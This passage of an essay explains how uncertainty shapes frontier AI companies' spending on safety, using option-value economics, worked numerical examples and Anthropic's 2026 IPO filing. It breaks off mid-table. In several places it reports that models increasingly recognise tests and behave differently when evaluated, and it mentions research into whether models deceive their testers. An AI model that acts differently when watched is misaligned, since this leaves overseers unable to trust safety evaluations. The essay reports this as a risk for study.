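# How uncertainty about frontier AI affects what companies spend on safety

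## What counts as safety spending, and what companies are uncertain about

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They sell access to their models, and their largest expense is computing power. Much of their research is capability research, which improves what models can do. A smaller part of their effort goes to safety work, meaning the research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and security meant to reduce harm from AI models. The revenue a company gives up when it delays or restricts a model for safety also counts as safety spending.

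Companies set the size of that smaller part without knowing how large the risks are, how well the work reduces them, or what their models will earn. Economists have long argued that a company unsure of a project's payoff may hold back money it would otherwise spend. It is less clear that this applies to safety budgets, because the benefit of safety work is the harm it prevents, and uncertainty about a harm can justify more protection as easily as less. Still, a company that sincerely values safety could spend less on it than it would if it knew more.

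Much of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator.

### The forms of safety work

Later sections consider, for each form of safety spending, whether a company can recover what it spent if the work proves unnecessary, and whether it can delay the work. Economists call spending that a company cannot recover "irreversible."

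Staff are the most flexible form of safety spending. A company can't recover wages it has already paid, but it can move safety researchers back to other work within weeks, and move other employees into safety just as fast. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A company can postpone such moves, though people new to a subject need time to become useful in it.

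Anthropic has agreed to pay for some $475 billion of data-centre capacity over the next decade, most of it noncancelable, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company owes that money however it uses the computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Using compute for safety research therefore means giving up whatever else the same chips would have done. Either customers get less service now, or capability research slows and better models arrive later. A company can postpone safety research, but in Gan's model an hour of compute protects more when it comes early, because safety knowledge accumulates and scales down every later danger.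 A company has less choice about automated monitors that check customers' requests for misuse, since they have to run whenever the model runs.

A company cannot recover the weeks it spends testing a model before release. But postponing the tests until after release makes them less useful, because the harm they are meant to detect can already happen by then. Anthropic warns investors, in a passage quoted by The New Republic, that some capabilities may come to light only after release and force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A company that tests late therefore replaces the known cost of testing before release with an unknown and possibly larger one.

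Companies can recover only part of what they spend on security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic cannot recover the labour spent on the fixes, but the clusters keep much of their value because they also train and run models. Security work is easy to put off, but if somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, no later spending can get the stolen copy back.

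The largest item of safety spending may be delay, which appears on no budget line. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. In November the company moved the start of its next model's training to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quotes Amodei on "costly delays". A company can lift a restriction at any time, but it cannot recover the sales and the lead over rivals that it lost in the meantime. It also cannot postpone a delay in the ordinary sense, because once it has released a model, it can no longer hold that model back.

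Safety spending has no sharp boundary. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to publish how they use their compute, but concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. They would count any work with a capability benefit as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. This rule would exclude some alignment research that would count as safety work if classified by purpose.

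### Five unknowns

Companies are uncertain how likely serious harm is. Wang and Soni reported for Reuters that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Gan uses 75% and 25% chances of catastrophe as scenarios based on judgment, not as estimates. Testing reduces the uncertainty less than one would hope because models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which Anthropic told investors is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, so it has no fixed probability. If he is right, safety budgets partly determine the likelihood of harm, and companies cannot treat that likelihood simply as an input when setting them.

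Companies also don't know how large the harm would be or who would pay for it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the risk that people could sue Anthropic over harm its models cause. A lawsuit recovers only part of a very large loss, however. Some costs would also fall on companies that did nothing wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry.

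Companies also do not know how much a given amount of safety work reduces harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". The company also calls the returns on its safety spending unclear.

Holding a model back costs a company whatever the model would have earned, which is hard to predict. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and, within two weeks, at around $1.3 trillion. Cheaper competitors add to the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, trail the leading closed American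 models by just over four months. Safety work may also raise earnings. In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider invests in safety because the businesses that use its models bear safety-related costs and will pay more for access to a safer one. Companies have to guess how much more real customers would pay.

Companies are also uncertain about future regulation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If lawmakers pass such a law, the safety work a company does today becomes a requirement for selling its models. If they do not, a company that did the work early may have given up revenue that its rivals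 kept. Uncertainty about regulation is aggregate, meaning that every company faces it together, while uncertainty about one model's earnings is mostly firm-specific.

### A higher risk and a less well known risk

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Uncertainty is how widely the outcomes are spread around that average. A mean-preserving spread widens the range of outcomes without changing the average. Ambiguity means that nobody knows the probabilities.

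Suppose a company is about to release a model that may do harm next year, and it can buy a $35 million safeguard that would prevent the harm entirely. Suppose also that the company gives harm to others the same full weight as harm to itself.

| Situation | Possible harm | Probability | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $40 million or $60 million | 50% each | $50 million |
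| The risk looks higher | $60 million or $80 million | 50% each | $70 million |
| Mean-preserving spread | $0 or $100 million | 50% each | $50 million |
| Ambiguity | $0 or $100 million | Unknown; estimates for the larger harm run from 20% to 80% | Between $20 million and $80 million |

When the risk looks higher, the most the company would pay for the safeguard rises from $50 million to $70 million. If the range of possible risks widens but the average stays the same (a mean-preserving spread), a company that considers only averages and must decide immediately would still pay up to $50 million.

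The wider spread of possible harm starts to matter once the company can find out, before any harm occurs, which outcome it faces. Before the spread widens, finding out has no value, because the safeguard is worth buying whether the harm is $40 million or $60 million. Afterward, there is an even chance that the company needs no safeguard, so it may hold back the $35 million until it knows. The value of postponing in this way is called the option to wait. If the company waits, this year's safety spending falls from $35 million to zero, even though the expected harm and how much the company cares about it have not changed.

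Dislike of risk pushes the other way. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the value of an AI investment to a risk-averse investor as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV stands for risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) and λ is the strength of the dislike. Treat harm as a negative return and set λ at 0.2. The standard deviation is $10 million at the starting point and $50 million after the spread, so the most the company would pay to be rid of the harm rises from $52 million to $60 million. The formula needs probabilities, though, which makes it useless under ambiguity. There a company that plans for the gloomiest estimate buys the safeguard, and one that trusts the rosiest, with its expected harm of $20 million, does not.

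Real news rarely fits just one row of the table. If researchers discover that a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a good test result becomes compatible with a wider range of actual behaviour. The result also becomes less reassuring, so expected harm rises along with the range of possible outcomes. A company that then increases its safety budget may be reacting to either change.

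### Amount and share

The safety share is safety spending as a fraction of a company's research spending or compute. It can rise even when the amount spent on safety falls. For example, a company might spend $940 million on capability research and $60 million on safety, a share of 6%. If it cuts capability research to $540 million and safety to $50 million in hard times, it spends a sixth less on safety, but its safety share rises to 8.5%. When a company is growing, the share can fall while the amount rises. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company whose safety share falls from 5% to 4% over six months still increases its safety compute by 60%.

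The safety share also depends on which total it is measured against. In an illustrative disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up, capability research takes 64% of compute, other research 4%, and misuse monitors another 4%, with the rest serving customers or idle. If all the other research is safety research, the safety share is 4% of total compute, 6% of research compute, or 8% of total compute with the monitors included. Anthropic put its own safety share at about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, but gave investors no corresponding dollar amount.

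It is unclear whether the share of compute spent on safety or the absolute amount matters more. Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share. If it depends on the amount instead, learning will slow when the amount falls, even if the share rises.

### The question

The question is whether a company's safety spending (*S*) falls when the spread of possible outcomes (*u*) rises, while the harm it expects on average (*m*) and the value it places on avoiding a given harm (*v*) stay fixed. The other averages must also stay fixed, because a company that comes to expect less from its safety research, or more revenue from an early release, has a reason to cut the safety budget even if its uncertainty hasn't changed.

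Uncertainty reduces safety spending if a wider range of possible outcomes leads a company to spend less on safety than it otherwise would, while its average estimates and its concern for safety stay the same. Postponed spending also counts as a reduction if the harm could occur during the delay. A fall in safety's share of total spending is not enough by itself.

Anthropic's delay shows how hard the condition is to meet in practice, because Amodei's view of the average had changed. He had written in September that the preceding months had convinced him the risks called for more prudence. Although his statement that no specific incident prompted the delay might suggest that uncertainty raised safety spending, the delay is poor evidence on the effect of the spread in either direction.

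Low safety budgets also have simpler explanations, which would apply even if a company knew every probability exactly. The company may expect little harm (a small *m*), not care much about harm (a small *v*), or care only about the part of the harm it bears itself. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a theoretical model, owners install AI capacity according to their private return and take the shared risk as given, so no single owner has a reason to install less because of that risk.

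Indifference is hard to confirm or rule out from the outside. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, but the duty doesn't specify an amount of money. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the S-1 as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Neither Amodei nor thezvi gives a figure for *v*.

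Changes in a safety budget over time are more informative than its level. The simpler explanations are enough if the budget is low in calm periods and no lower in uncertain ones, but not if it drops when uncertainty rises and recovers when uncertainty fades while expected harm stays steady. No known study has made that comparison for AI safety budgets, so any answer has to draw on theory and on how companies in other industries change their research and investment when uncertainty rises. Applying evidence from those companies to a frontier AI company is an inference.

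## Why a company may postpone safety work it values

The usual advice to undertake any project that is worth more than it costs fails when a company cannot recover its money and can learn more by waiting. Ben Bernanke showed this in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a 1980 working paper that became a journal article in 1983. A company that commits today gives up the chance to see next year's news and stay out if the news is bad, so a project has to earn enough to make up for losing that chance. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) sets out the approach at length and covers hiring and new products as well as equipment.

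These economists were not writing about AI safety, but their reasoning applies to it if the return on a safety programme is the harm prevented, valued at what the company thinks avoiding it is worth.

### A two-year example

Suppose a safety programme costs 100 and the company cannot get the money back. The programme prevents harm worth 180 if a certain danger is serious and 40 if it is mild. The company thinks the two cases equally likely, so it expects a benefit of 110. By next year it will know whether the danger is serious, even if it has not started the programme. Waiting a year forfeits 10 of the benefit, because the programme protects nobody in the meantime. For simplicity, the example ignores interest.

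Starting now is worth 110 minus 100, or 10. If the company waits and the danger proves serious, it spends 100 for a benefit of 170 and gains 70. If the danger proves mild, it spends nothing and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 35 on average, so the company waits even though the programme is already worth more than it costs.

Now suppose the benefit is either 120 or 100, which has the same average.

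| Possible benefit | Average | Value of starting now | Value of waiting | Spending this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 or 100 | 110 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 180 or 40 | 110 | 10 | 35 | 0 |

As with the $35 million safeguard, the wider spread alone is enough to stop this year's spending.

Waiting is better in the wider case because the company avoids a possible loss of 60 on a programme that costs 100 and turns out to be worth 40. The chance of that loss is one half, so avoiding it is worth 30. Delay costs the company 10 in the half of cases where it goes ahead later, or 5 on average. The net gain from waiting is therefore 25, which is the difference between the expected value of waiting (35) and of starting now (10). Bernanke's general rule uses the same comparison. A company should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake,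 multiplied by the size of the mistake. In this example, starting now becomes the better choice if going ahead later would forfeit more than 60, instead of 10.

The size of the benefit in good outcomes does not affect the choice between starting now and waiting. If the programme would prevent harm worth 280 in the serious case instead of 180, starting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 85. Both values are higher than before, but the gap is still 25, so the company still waits. Bernanke proves more generally that the spread of good outcomes does not affect the timing, while worse or more likely bad outcomes favour delay.

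A safety programme turns out to be a mistake if the danger is milder than the company feared or if the method doesn't work. A company has a new reason to wait when either starts to look more likely, but not when it learns only that the worst case is worse than it thought. This is easy to get backwards because bad news for the programme, such as a milder danger, is often good news for everyone else.

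A company can also hold back because it does not know which safety work to fund. Bernanke describes an economy that imports energy and faces an exporters' cartel that may or may not last. Energy-intensive machines earn the most if the cartel collapses and the least if it survives, while energy-saving machines earn a middling amount either way. Investors may buy neither kind for a time, even though they do not mind risk, every machine earns something and idle money earns nothing, because money spent on the wrong machine can't later be spent on the right one. Once they are nearly sure that the cartel will last, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines at once.

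A frontier AI company with few safety researchers is in a similar position if it cannot tell whether its next models will need better monitoring or a different way of training. The company may be sure that some safety work is worth doing and still not commit to any. The comparison is weaker the more easily researchers can switch between the two kinds of work, because investors in Bernanke's example cannot switch their machines to another use.

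### How much benefit is enough

In the example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. More often, a company's estimate of what a programme is worth keeps changing. McDonald and Siegel solved this harder problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper published in a journal in 1986. In their model, the project's value, V, rises and falls at random, its cost, C, is fixed, and the company can invest at any time.

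The company picks a trigger value, V\*, and invests the first time V reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, V\* − C, but the gain comes later and so is worth less today. On average, a dollar that the company receives when V first reaches V\* is worth (V/V\*)^b today, where b is a number greater than 1. The company therefore chooses the trigger that makes (V\* − C) · (V/V\*)^b as large as possible, which gives

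V\* = [b / (b − 1)] · C

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² }

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. For comparison, McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 20%. The payout rate, δ, is what the company gives up each year by not having the project, as a fraction of the project's value. For a risk-neutral company, δ equals the interest rate minus the expected growth rate of V.

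If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, b is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility is 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. The company would therefore fund a safety programme that costs 100 and is worth 250 if volatility were 20%, but postpone it if volatility were 40%, even though the programme's estimated current value is the same in both cases.

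The multiple is lower when a safeguard may lose value while the company waits, for example because customers are moving away from the model it would protect. It is also lower when the harm could happen first and leave nothing to prevent. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The table gives the formula's multiples at an interest rate of 4%.

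| Volatility | Value neither grows nor shrinks | Value shrinks by 5% a year | 10% chance each year that the harm comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Even for urgent work, doubling the volatility raises the multiple by roughly half. Expected growth in the programme's value also raises it. At 20% volatility, the multiple is 3.4 if the value grows by 2% a year, instead of 2. A company would expect such growth if it thinks the danger will come mainly from models it will build several years from now.

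These numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. McDonald and Siegel assume that the company always knows what the project would be worth if it invested today, and no AI company knows that about its safety work. They also assume at first that investors are indifferent to risk, but find that risk aversion can reverse the effect of volatility.

### Four conditions

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this method to investment in AI itself. In their model, a company pays for research towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable and general than the systems of 2022, and decides when to launch it on the market. Breakthroughs and backlashes make the profit from a launch jump up or down, and the company launches once that profit passes a threshold. More frequent or larger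 jumps can make the company launch earlier or later, depending on whether the upward jumps outweigh the downward ones. The investment in this model is not safety spending, but a company that postpones its launch may use some of the extra time to make its system safer.

The conclusion that uncertainty cuts safety budgets depends on four assumptions: the company cannot recover what it spends on safety work, it can postpone the work, news about whether the work is needed arrives even if the company does nothing, and the company loses little by waiting. In the two-year example, where the benefit is 180 or 40, the company starts at once if any of these assumptions fails badly enough.

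| Assumption | The company starts now if |
| --- | --- |
| It cannot recover the money | it can stop after a year and get back more than 80 of the 100 |
| It can postpone the work | the programme is available only this year |
| News arrives without the work | the news is right less than about 64% of the time |
| Delay costs little | delay forfeits more than 60 |

The refund of 80 takes into account the benefit of 10 that the programme brings in its first year. If the danger proves mild, the company stops the programme, keeps the 10 and gets the refund, leaving it with an overall loss of 10. If the danger proves serious, the company gains 80. The average gain is 35, the same as from waiting.

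The 64% figure applies to news that is wrong equally often in both directions. Half the time the news is alarming, and the company then expects a benefit of about 120 from a programme that costs 100. A gain of 20 half the time is worth 10, no more than starting now. If the company learns nothing, waiting is worth zero. Bernanke makes the same point about the whole economy, that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

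Some of the deepest doubts about AI risk may last for years, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. This seriously weakens the argument for waiting, since a company that expects to be as unsure next year as it is today gains nothing by waiting for clarity. The option to wait matters most for narrower questions that time will answer, such as whether customers misuse a new feature or whether a cheaper safeguard becomes available.

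### Four kinds of safety work

Replacing the security systems that protect a company's model weights comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The company cannot recover the labour, can easily postpone the project, and learns about the threat from attacks on other companies. The work also takes a long time and comes in stages. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) finds that uncertainty depresses investment more when a company builds a project in stages and can reconsider along the way. Money spent on the early stages brings little benefit until the last one is finished, which leaves more time for new information to make that spending a mistake.

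The weak point in the case for postponing the rebuild is that the weights could be stolen in the meantime. A theft can't be undone, so the last column of the table of multiples applies, and the company needs to estimate the chance of theft in any given year. If it puts that chance at 10%, then at a volatility of 20% it should start once the rebuild is worth one and a half times its cost. A company that thinks theft very unlikely should wait until the rebuild is worth closer to twice its cost. Two companies that care equally about security could therefore reasonably make different choices.

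A specialist team meets the conditions for waiting less well. The company pays wages monthly, so it never has to commit the whole cost at once. It cannot recover the money it spends on finding the specialists or the months they need to become productive. If the danger proves mild, most of them can do other research, though their special knowledge may lose its value. The team also produces much of the information the company would be waiting for. A group that studies whether models deceive their testers may be the company's best way of finding out whether deception is a problem. Bernanke notes that a company may have a reason to invest under uncertainty when it learns from the investment itself. A company therefore has more reason to delay hiring fifty people with one narrow skill than to delay hiring five.

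The argument for waiting mostly fails for compute that a company can reassign. A company that moves chips to safety research in March can move them back in April, losing only a month's use of them. This is true even if its data-centre contracts are noncancelable. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, the opportunity to expand later generally weakens the incentive to invest now, while the opportunity to disinvest strengthens it. A company with pooled compute has both opportunities, and being able to move chips back easily removes most of the risk that makes waiting worthwhile.

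The option to wait is therefore a poor explanation for a small safety share of compute, such as the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026. The expected benefits of safety work, or the value of other uses of the chips, would explain it better. An exception is a long training run for a safety experiment that yields nothing if the company stops it halfway, because such a run ties up compute much as a building project ties up money.

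A test before release meets only one of the conditions clearly: the company cannot recover the weeks it spends. Postponing the test until after the release defeats much of its purpose, and the company cannot get the information by waiting, because the test is what produces it. If anything, the option to wait favours testing here, since the company cannot take back a release and testing lets it learn more first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of finishing second reduces the value of waiting in a race between developers.

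A company has more reason to delay building a new test than to delay running an existing one. Specialists may need months to develop a reliable test for an ability that no model yet has, and the ability may never appear. If the company waits, it will learn from each new model how close the ability is. The case for waiting is fairly strong as long as enough time remains to build the test before a model has the ability. A company that waits longer may finish a model and have no good way to test it.

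### A weaker response to news

Uncertainty can also make a safety budget less responsive to new evidence. Suppose researchers show that a safety method works better than expected, and the value of a programme that costs 100 rises from 150 to 220. At 20% volatility, with interest and payout rates of 4%, the company starts the programme once it is worth 200, so the news adds 100 to safety spending. At 40% volatility, the company waits until the programme is worth about 370, so the same news adds nothing to spending.

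*Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (Bloom, Bond and van Reenen, 2007) gives a general reason why uncertainty makes companies slower to change investments that they can only partly reverse. A company expands a project when its value rises above an upper threshold and cuts back when it falls below a lower one. Between the two, the company does nothing, because either change would cost money that it may later regret spending. Greater uncertainty moves the thresholds apart, so the same news is less likely to push a project past either one. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Van Reenen and Bond (2006) report that investment typically responds half as much to a change in demand in the first year when uncertainty is at its upper quartile as when it is at its lower quartile.

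Evidence that an AI model is more dangerous than a company thought should lead it to spend more on safety. But if safety work behaves like the investment in these economic models, an uncertain company will react less to an alarming result than a confident one that cares equally about safety. Bloom and his co-authors similarly expect government policy to have less effect on investment after a major shock, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the same reasoning, a subsidy for safety research might have the least effect when companies are most unsure about the risks. This is an inference from investment in factories and machinery, and it should hold better for a security rebuild than for compute that a company can reassign within days.

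Caution also makes companies slower to cut safety spending. A company that would struggle to rebuild a specialist team has a reason to keep it through a run of reassuring results, especially if it thinks the next results could be very different. Slower starts and slower cuts partly offset each other over the years, so the option to wait does not necessarily lower the average safety budget. If companies are waiting because of uncertainty, their safety spending should follow their estimates of risk closely when uncertainty is low and much less closely when it is high, whereas an indifferent company's spending would not follow those estimates in either case.

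## When knowing less is a reason to do more safety work

A company that can wait to learn more has a reason to prefer whichever choice it can reverse more easily. With an expensive safety programme, that usually means not starting yet. With a new model, it means delaying the release, because the company can still release the model next year but can't undo harm the model has done once released. In that case, uncertainty raises the amount the company spends on safety, if the revenue lost to the delay is counted as spending.

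### Irreversible harm

Environmental economists worked out the argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of land that cannot later be restored. If people will later learn more about what the untouched land is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

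The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a model would earn 100 over its lifetime and is equally likely to cause harm worth 90 or 70, and the company counts harm to other people in full. The company will learn how harmful the model is within a year, whether or not it releases the model. Waiting that year costs 10 in revenue. Once the model is out, all the harm follows, even if the company later withdraws it.

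| Possible harm | Average harm | Value of releasing now | Value of holding back for a year | Revenue given up this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 or 70 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 or 40 | 80 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

When the harm is 120 or 40, a company that holds back releases the model only if the harm proves to be 40. It gains 50 in that case and nothing otherwise, so holding back is worth 25 on average. The wider spread leads the company to give up revenue for safety, even though the expected harm is the same.

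This result depends on the severe outcome. If the harm in the severe case were 140 instead of 120, releasing now would be worth 10, while holding back would still be worth 25. A milder good outcome changes both values equally, so it does not change the decision. In the two-year example, by contrast, the mild outcome determined the timing of the safety programme, and a worse worst case made no difference. Learning that the worst case is worse than anyone thought may therefore delay a release without bringing forward an expensive safety programme.

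The argument for holding back is weaker if the company can limit the harm after release. Suppose it could withdraw the model after a year, having earned 10 and caused only a tenth of the harm. Releasing now would then be worth 29, compared with 25 for holding back. So uncertainty is a better reason to delay publishing a model's weights, which the company can never recall, than to delay releasing a model that runs only on the company's own servers.

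The company also has to be able to get the information without releasing the model. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whether or not the land is developed. AI companies cannot always count on that, since Anthropic has warned investors that some capabilities may come to light only after release. If the company in the example learned nothing while holding the model back, the delay would cost it 10. A release to a few trusted customers might reveal much of the same information while putting fewer people at risk.

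Companies often choose how widely to release a model, not just whether to release it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some conclusions about all-or-nothing development need changing when a developer can choose any amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

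### Sunk costs and permanent damage

Many safeguards cost money that a company can't recover, and many of the harms they prevent are permanent. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, examines the same conflict in climate policy. There is a reason to wait, because a power company can't recover what it pays for equipment that cleans its emissions, but also a reason to act now, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Pindyck's calculations are for society as a whole, but they also apply to a company that gives full weight to harm to others.

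Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example of the conflict in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years to decide. Each ton already in the environment now costs society $20 a year. After ten years, that cost will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the interest rate is 4%.

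If the government waits, it saves ten years' interest on the $2 billion and may never have to spend the money. If it acts now, it avoids the damage from pollution it would otherwise have allowed. The table compares these two benefits, in billions of dollars at today's value.

| Situation | Saved by waiting | Damage avoided by acting now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
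| Pollutant decays by only 1% a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Future cost per ton is $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| Both of these changes | 1.33 | 0.99 | Wait |
| Starting point, but 90% of the money is recoverable | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |

Longer-lasting damage is enough to make the government act now at the original spread, but not at the wider one. Permanent harm is therefore a reason to spend more on protection at any given level of uncertainty, but it does not by itself mean that spending should rise with uncertainty.

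The 1998 model most clearly separates the effect of permanence from the effect of uncertainty. In it, the government can act at any time and the cost of pollution keeps changing. Without uncertainty, the government should act once a ton costs society $16 a year. If that cost has 20% volatility, the trigger rises to $32, and at 40% it is about $60. If the pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2%, Pindyck's formula lowers the trigger at 20% volatility from $32 to about $27. In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, but the delay is shorter when the damage lasts longer.

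Uncertainty can be a reason to act sooner if the cost of protection can be recovered. In the 2001 example, if the government can get back more than about 75% of its money, it acts at once even when the future cost per ton is $0 or $40. Pindyck also describes work by Charles Kolstad, who assumed that pollution is permanent. In that work, if protection involves no sunk cost, the faster society expects to learn about the damage, the less it should pollute at first. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early protection.

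For AI companies, this reasoning favours safety work that uses compute or staff they can easily reassign. If a company keeps its chips on capability research and the danger proves serious, it may be unable to make up the lost time. A security rebuild is harder to judge because the company can neither recover the money spent nor undo a theft.

Whether to act now also depends on how much the first steps cost. In another version of the 2001 example, the government can choose how far to cut emissions, and each further ton costs more to eliminate. It waits if eliminating the first ton costs $4,000, but acts at once if it costs $1,000. An AI company could likewise adopt its cheapest safeguards now and leave the expensive ones until it knows more.

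### Research that resolves the uncertainty

Much of what a company wants to know about safety will stay unknown until somebody does the research, for example whether a training method stops models from deceiving their users.

The safety programme in the earlier example costs 100 and prevents harm worth 180 or 40, with equal chances. Suppose the company can first run a pilot study that costs 10 and quickly reveals the true benefit. The company then goes ahead if the benefit is 180, gaining 80, and stops if it is 40. Running the pilot first is worth 30 on average (half of 80, minus the pilot's cost of 10), compared with 10 for starting the whole programme outright.

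If the benefit is either 120 or 100, the pilot is worth 0. The programme is worth its cost even at 100, so the pilot cannot prevent a mistake. The table also includes two cases in which the programme's average benefit is less than its cost.

| Possible benefit | Average | Value of starting outright | Value of a pilot first | Best choice | Average spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 or 100 | 110 | 10 | 0 | Start outright | 100 |
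| 180 or 40 | 110 | 10 | 30 | Pilot | 60 |
| 100 or 80 | 90 | −10 | −10 | Do neither | 0 |
| 160 or 20 | 90 | −10 | 20 | Pilot | 60 |

Greater uncertainty makes the pilot more attractive at both averages, but whether total spending rises or falls depends on what the company would otherwise have done. When the average benefit is 110, the company would otherwise have funded the programme for certain. It now runs a pilot and has an even chance of going on to fund the programme, so average spending falls from 100 to 60. When the average benefit is 90, the company would otherwise have spent nothing, so average spending rises to 60. Uncertainty therefore increases spending most on ideas that look slightly too weak to fund but might turn out very well.

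Roberts and Weitzman made a similar point about research in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). A project that looks unprofitable as a whole can be worth starting, because the early stages show whether the rest is worth paying for. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), Pindyck found that technical uncertainty makes starting more attractive, because a company can resolve it only by doing the work. He also found that uncertainty about outside conditions, such as the prices of materials, makes waiting more attractive.

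In the pilot example, if the company would learn the benefit (180 or 40) for free within a year, waiting would be worth 35, so it would wait instead of paying for a pilot worth 30. It would choose the pilot only if the pilot cost less than 5. If nobody would learn the answer without doing the research, waiting would be worth nothing and the company would run the pilot. Two equally uncertain companies could therefore make opposite decisions because only one expects an outside laboratory to publish the answer.

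A pilot must also be reliable. If it errs equally often in both directions and is right less than about 71% of the time, the company does better without it, starting the whole programme if the average benefit is 110 and doing nothing if it is 90. An AI company may find the result hard to trust if the model recognises that it is being tested. The company would then have to research better tests before running the pilot.

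### Dislike of risk

A company that dislikes risk will pay more than the expected harm to remove a danger entirely, but few safeguards do that. Some make harm less likely, such as security against theft of a model's weights, and others reduce its size, such as a procedure for shutting down a misused model within minutes. Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, trace this distinction to a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who called lowering the chance of a loss self-protection and lowering its size self-insurance.

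As Li and Peter report, Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt found in 1985 that greater risk aversion increases spending on making a loss smaller, but may or may not increase spending on making it less likely.

Suppose a company has 200 and may lose 100. Each safeguard in the table reduces the expected loss by 10, so a company that cares only about its expected loss would pay up to 10 for any of them. The risk-averse company values its money at the square root of the amount, so each unit it loses reduces that value by more than the one before.

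| What the safeguard does | Most a risk-neutral company would pay | Most a risk-averse company would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
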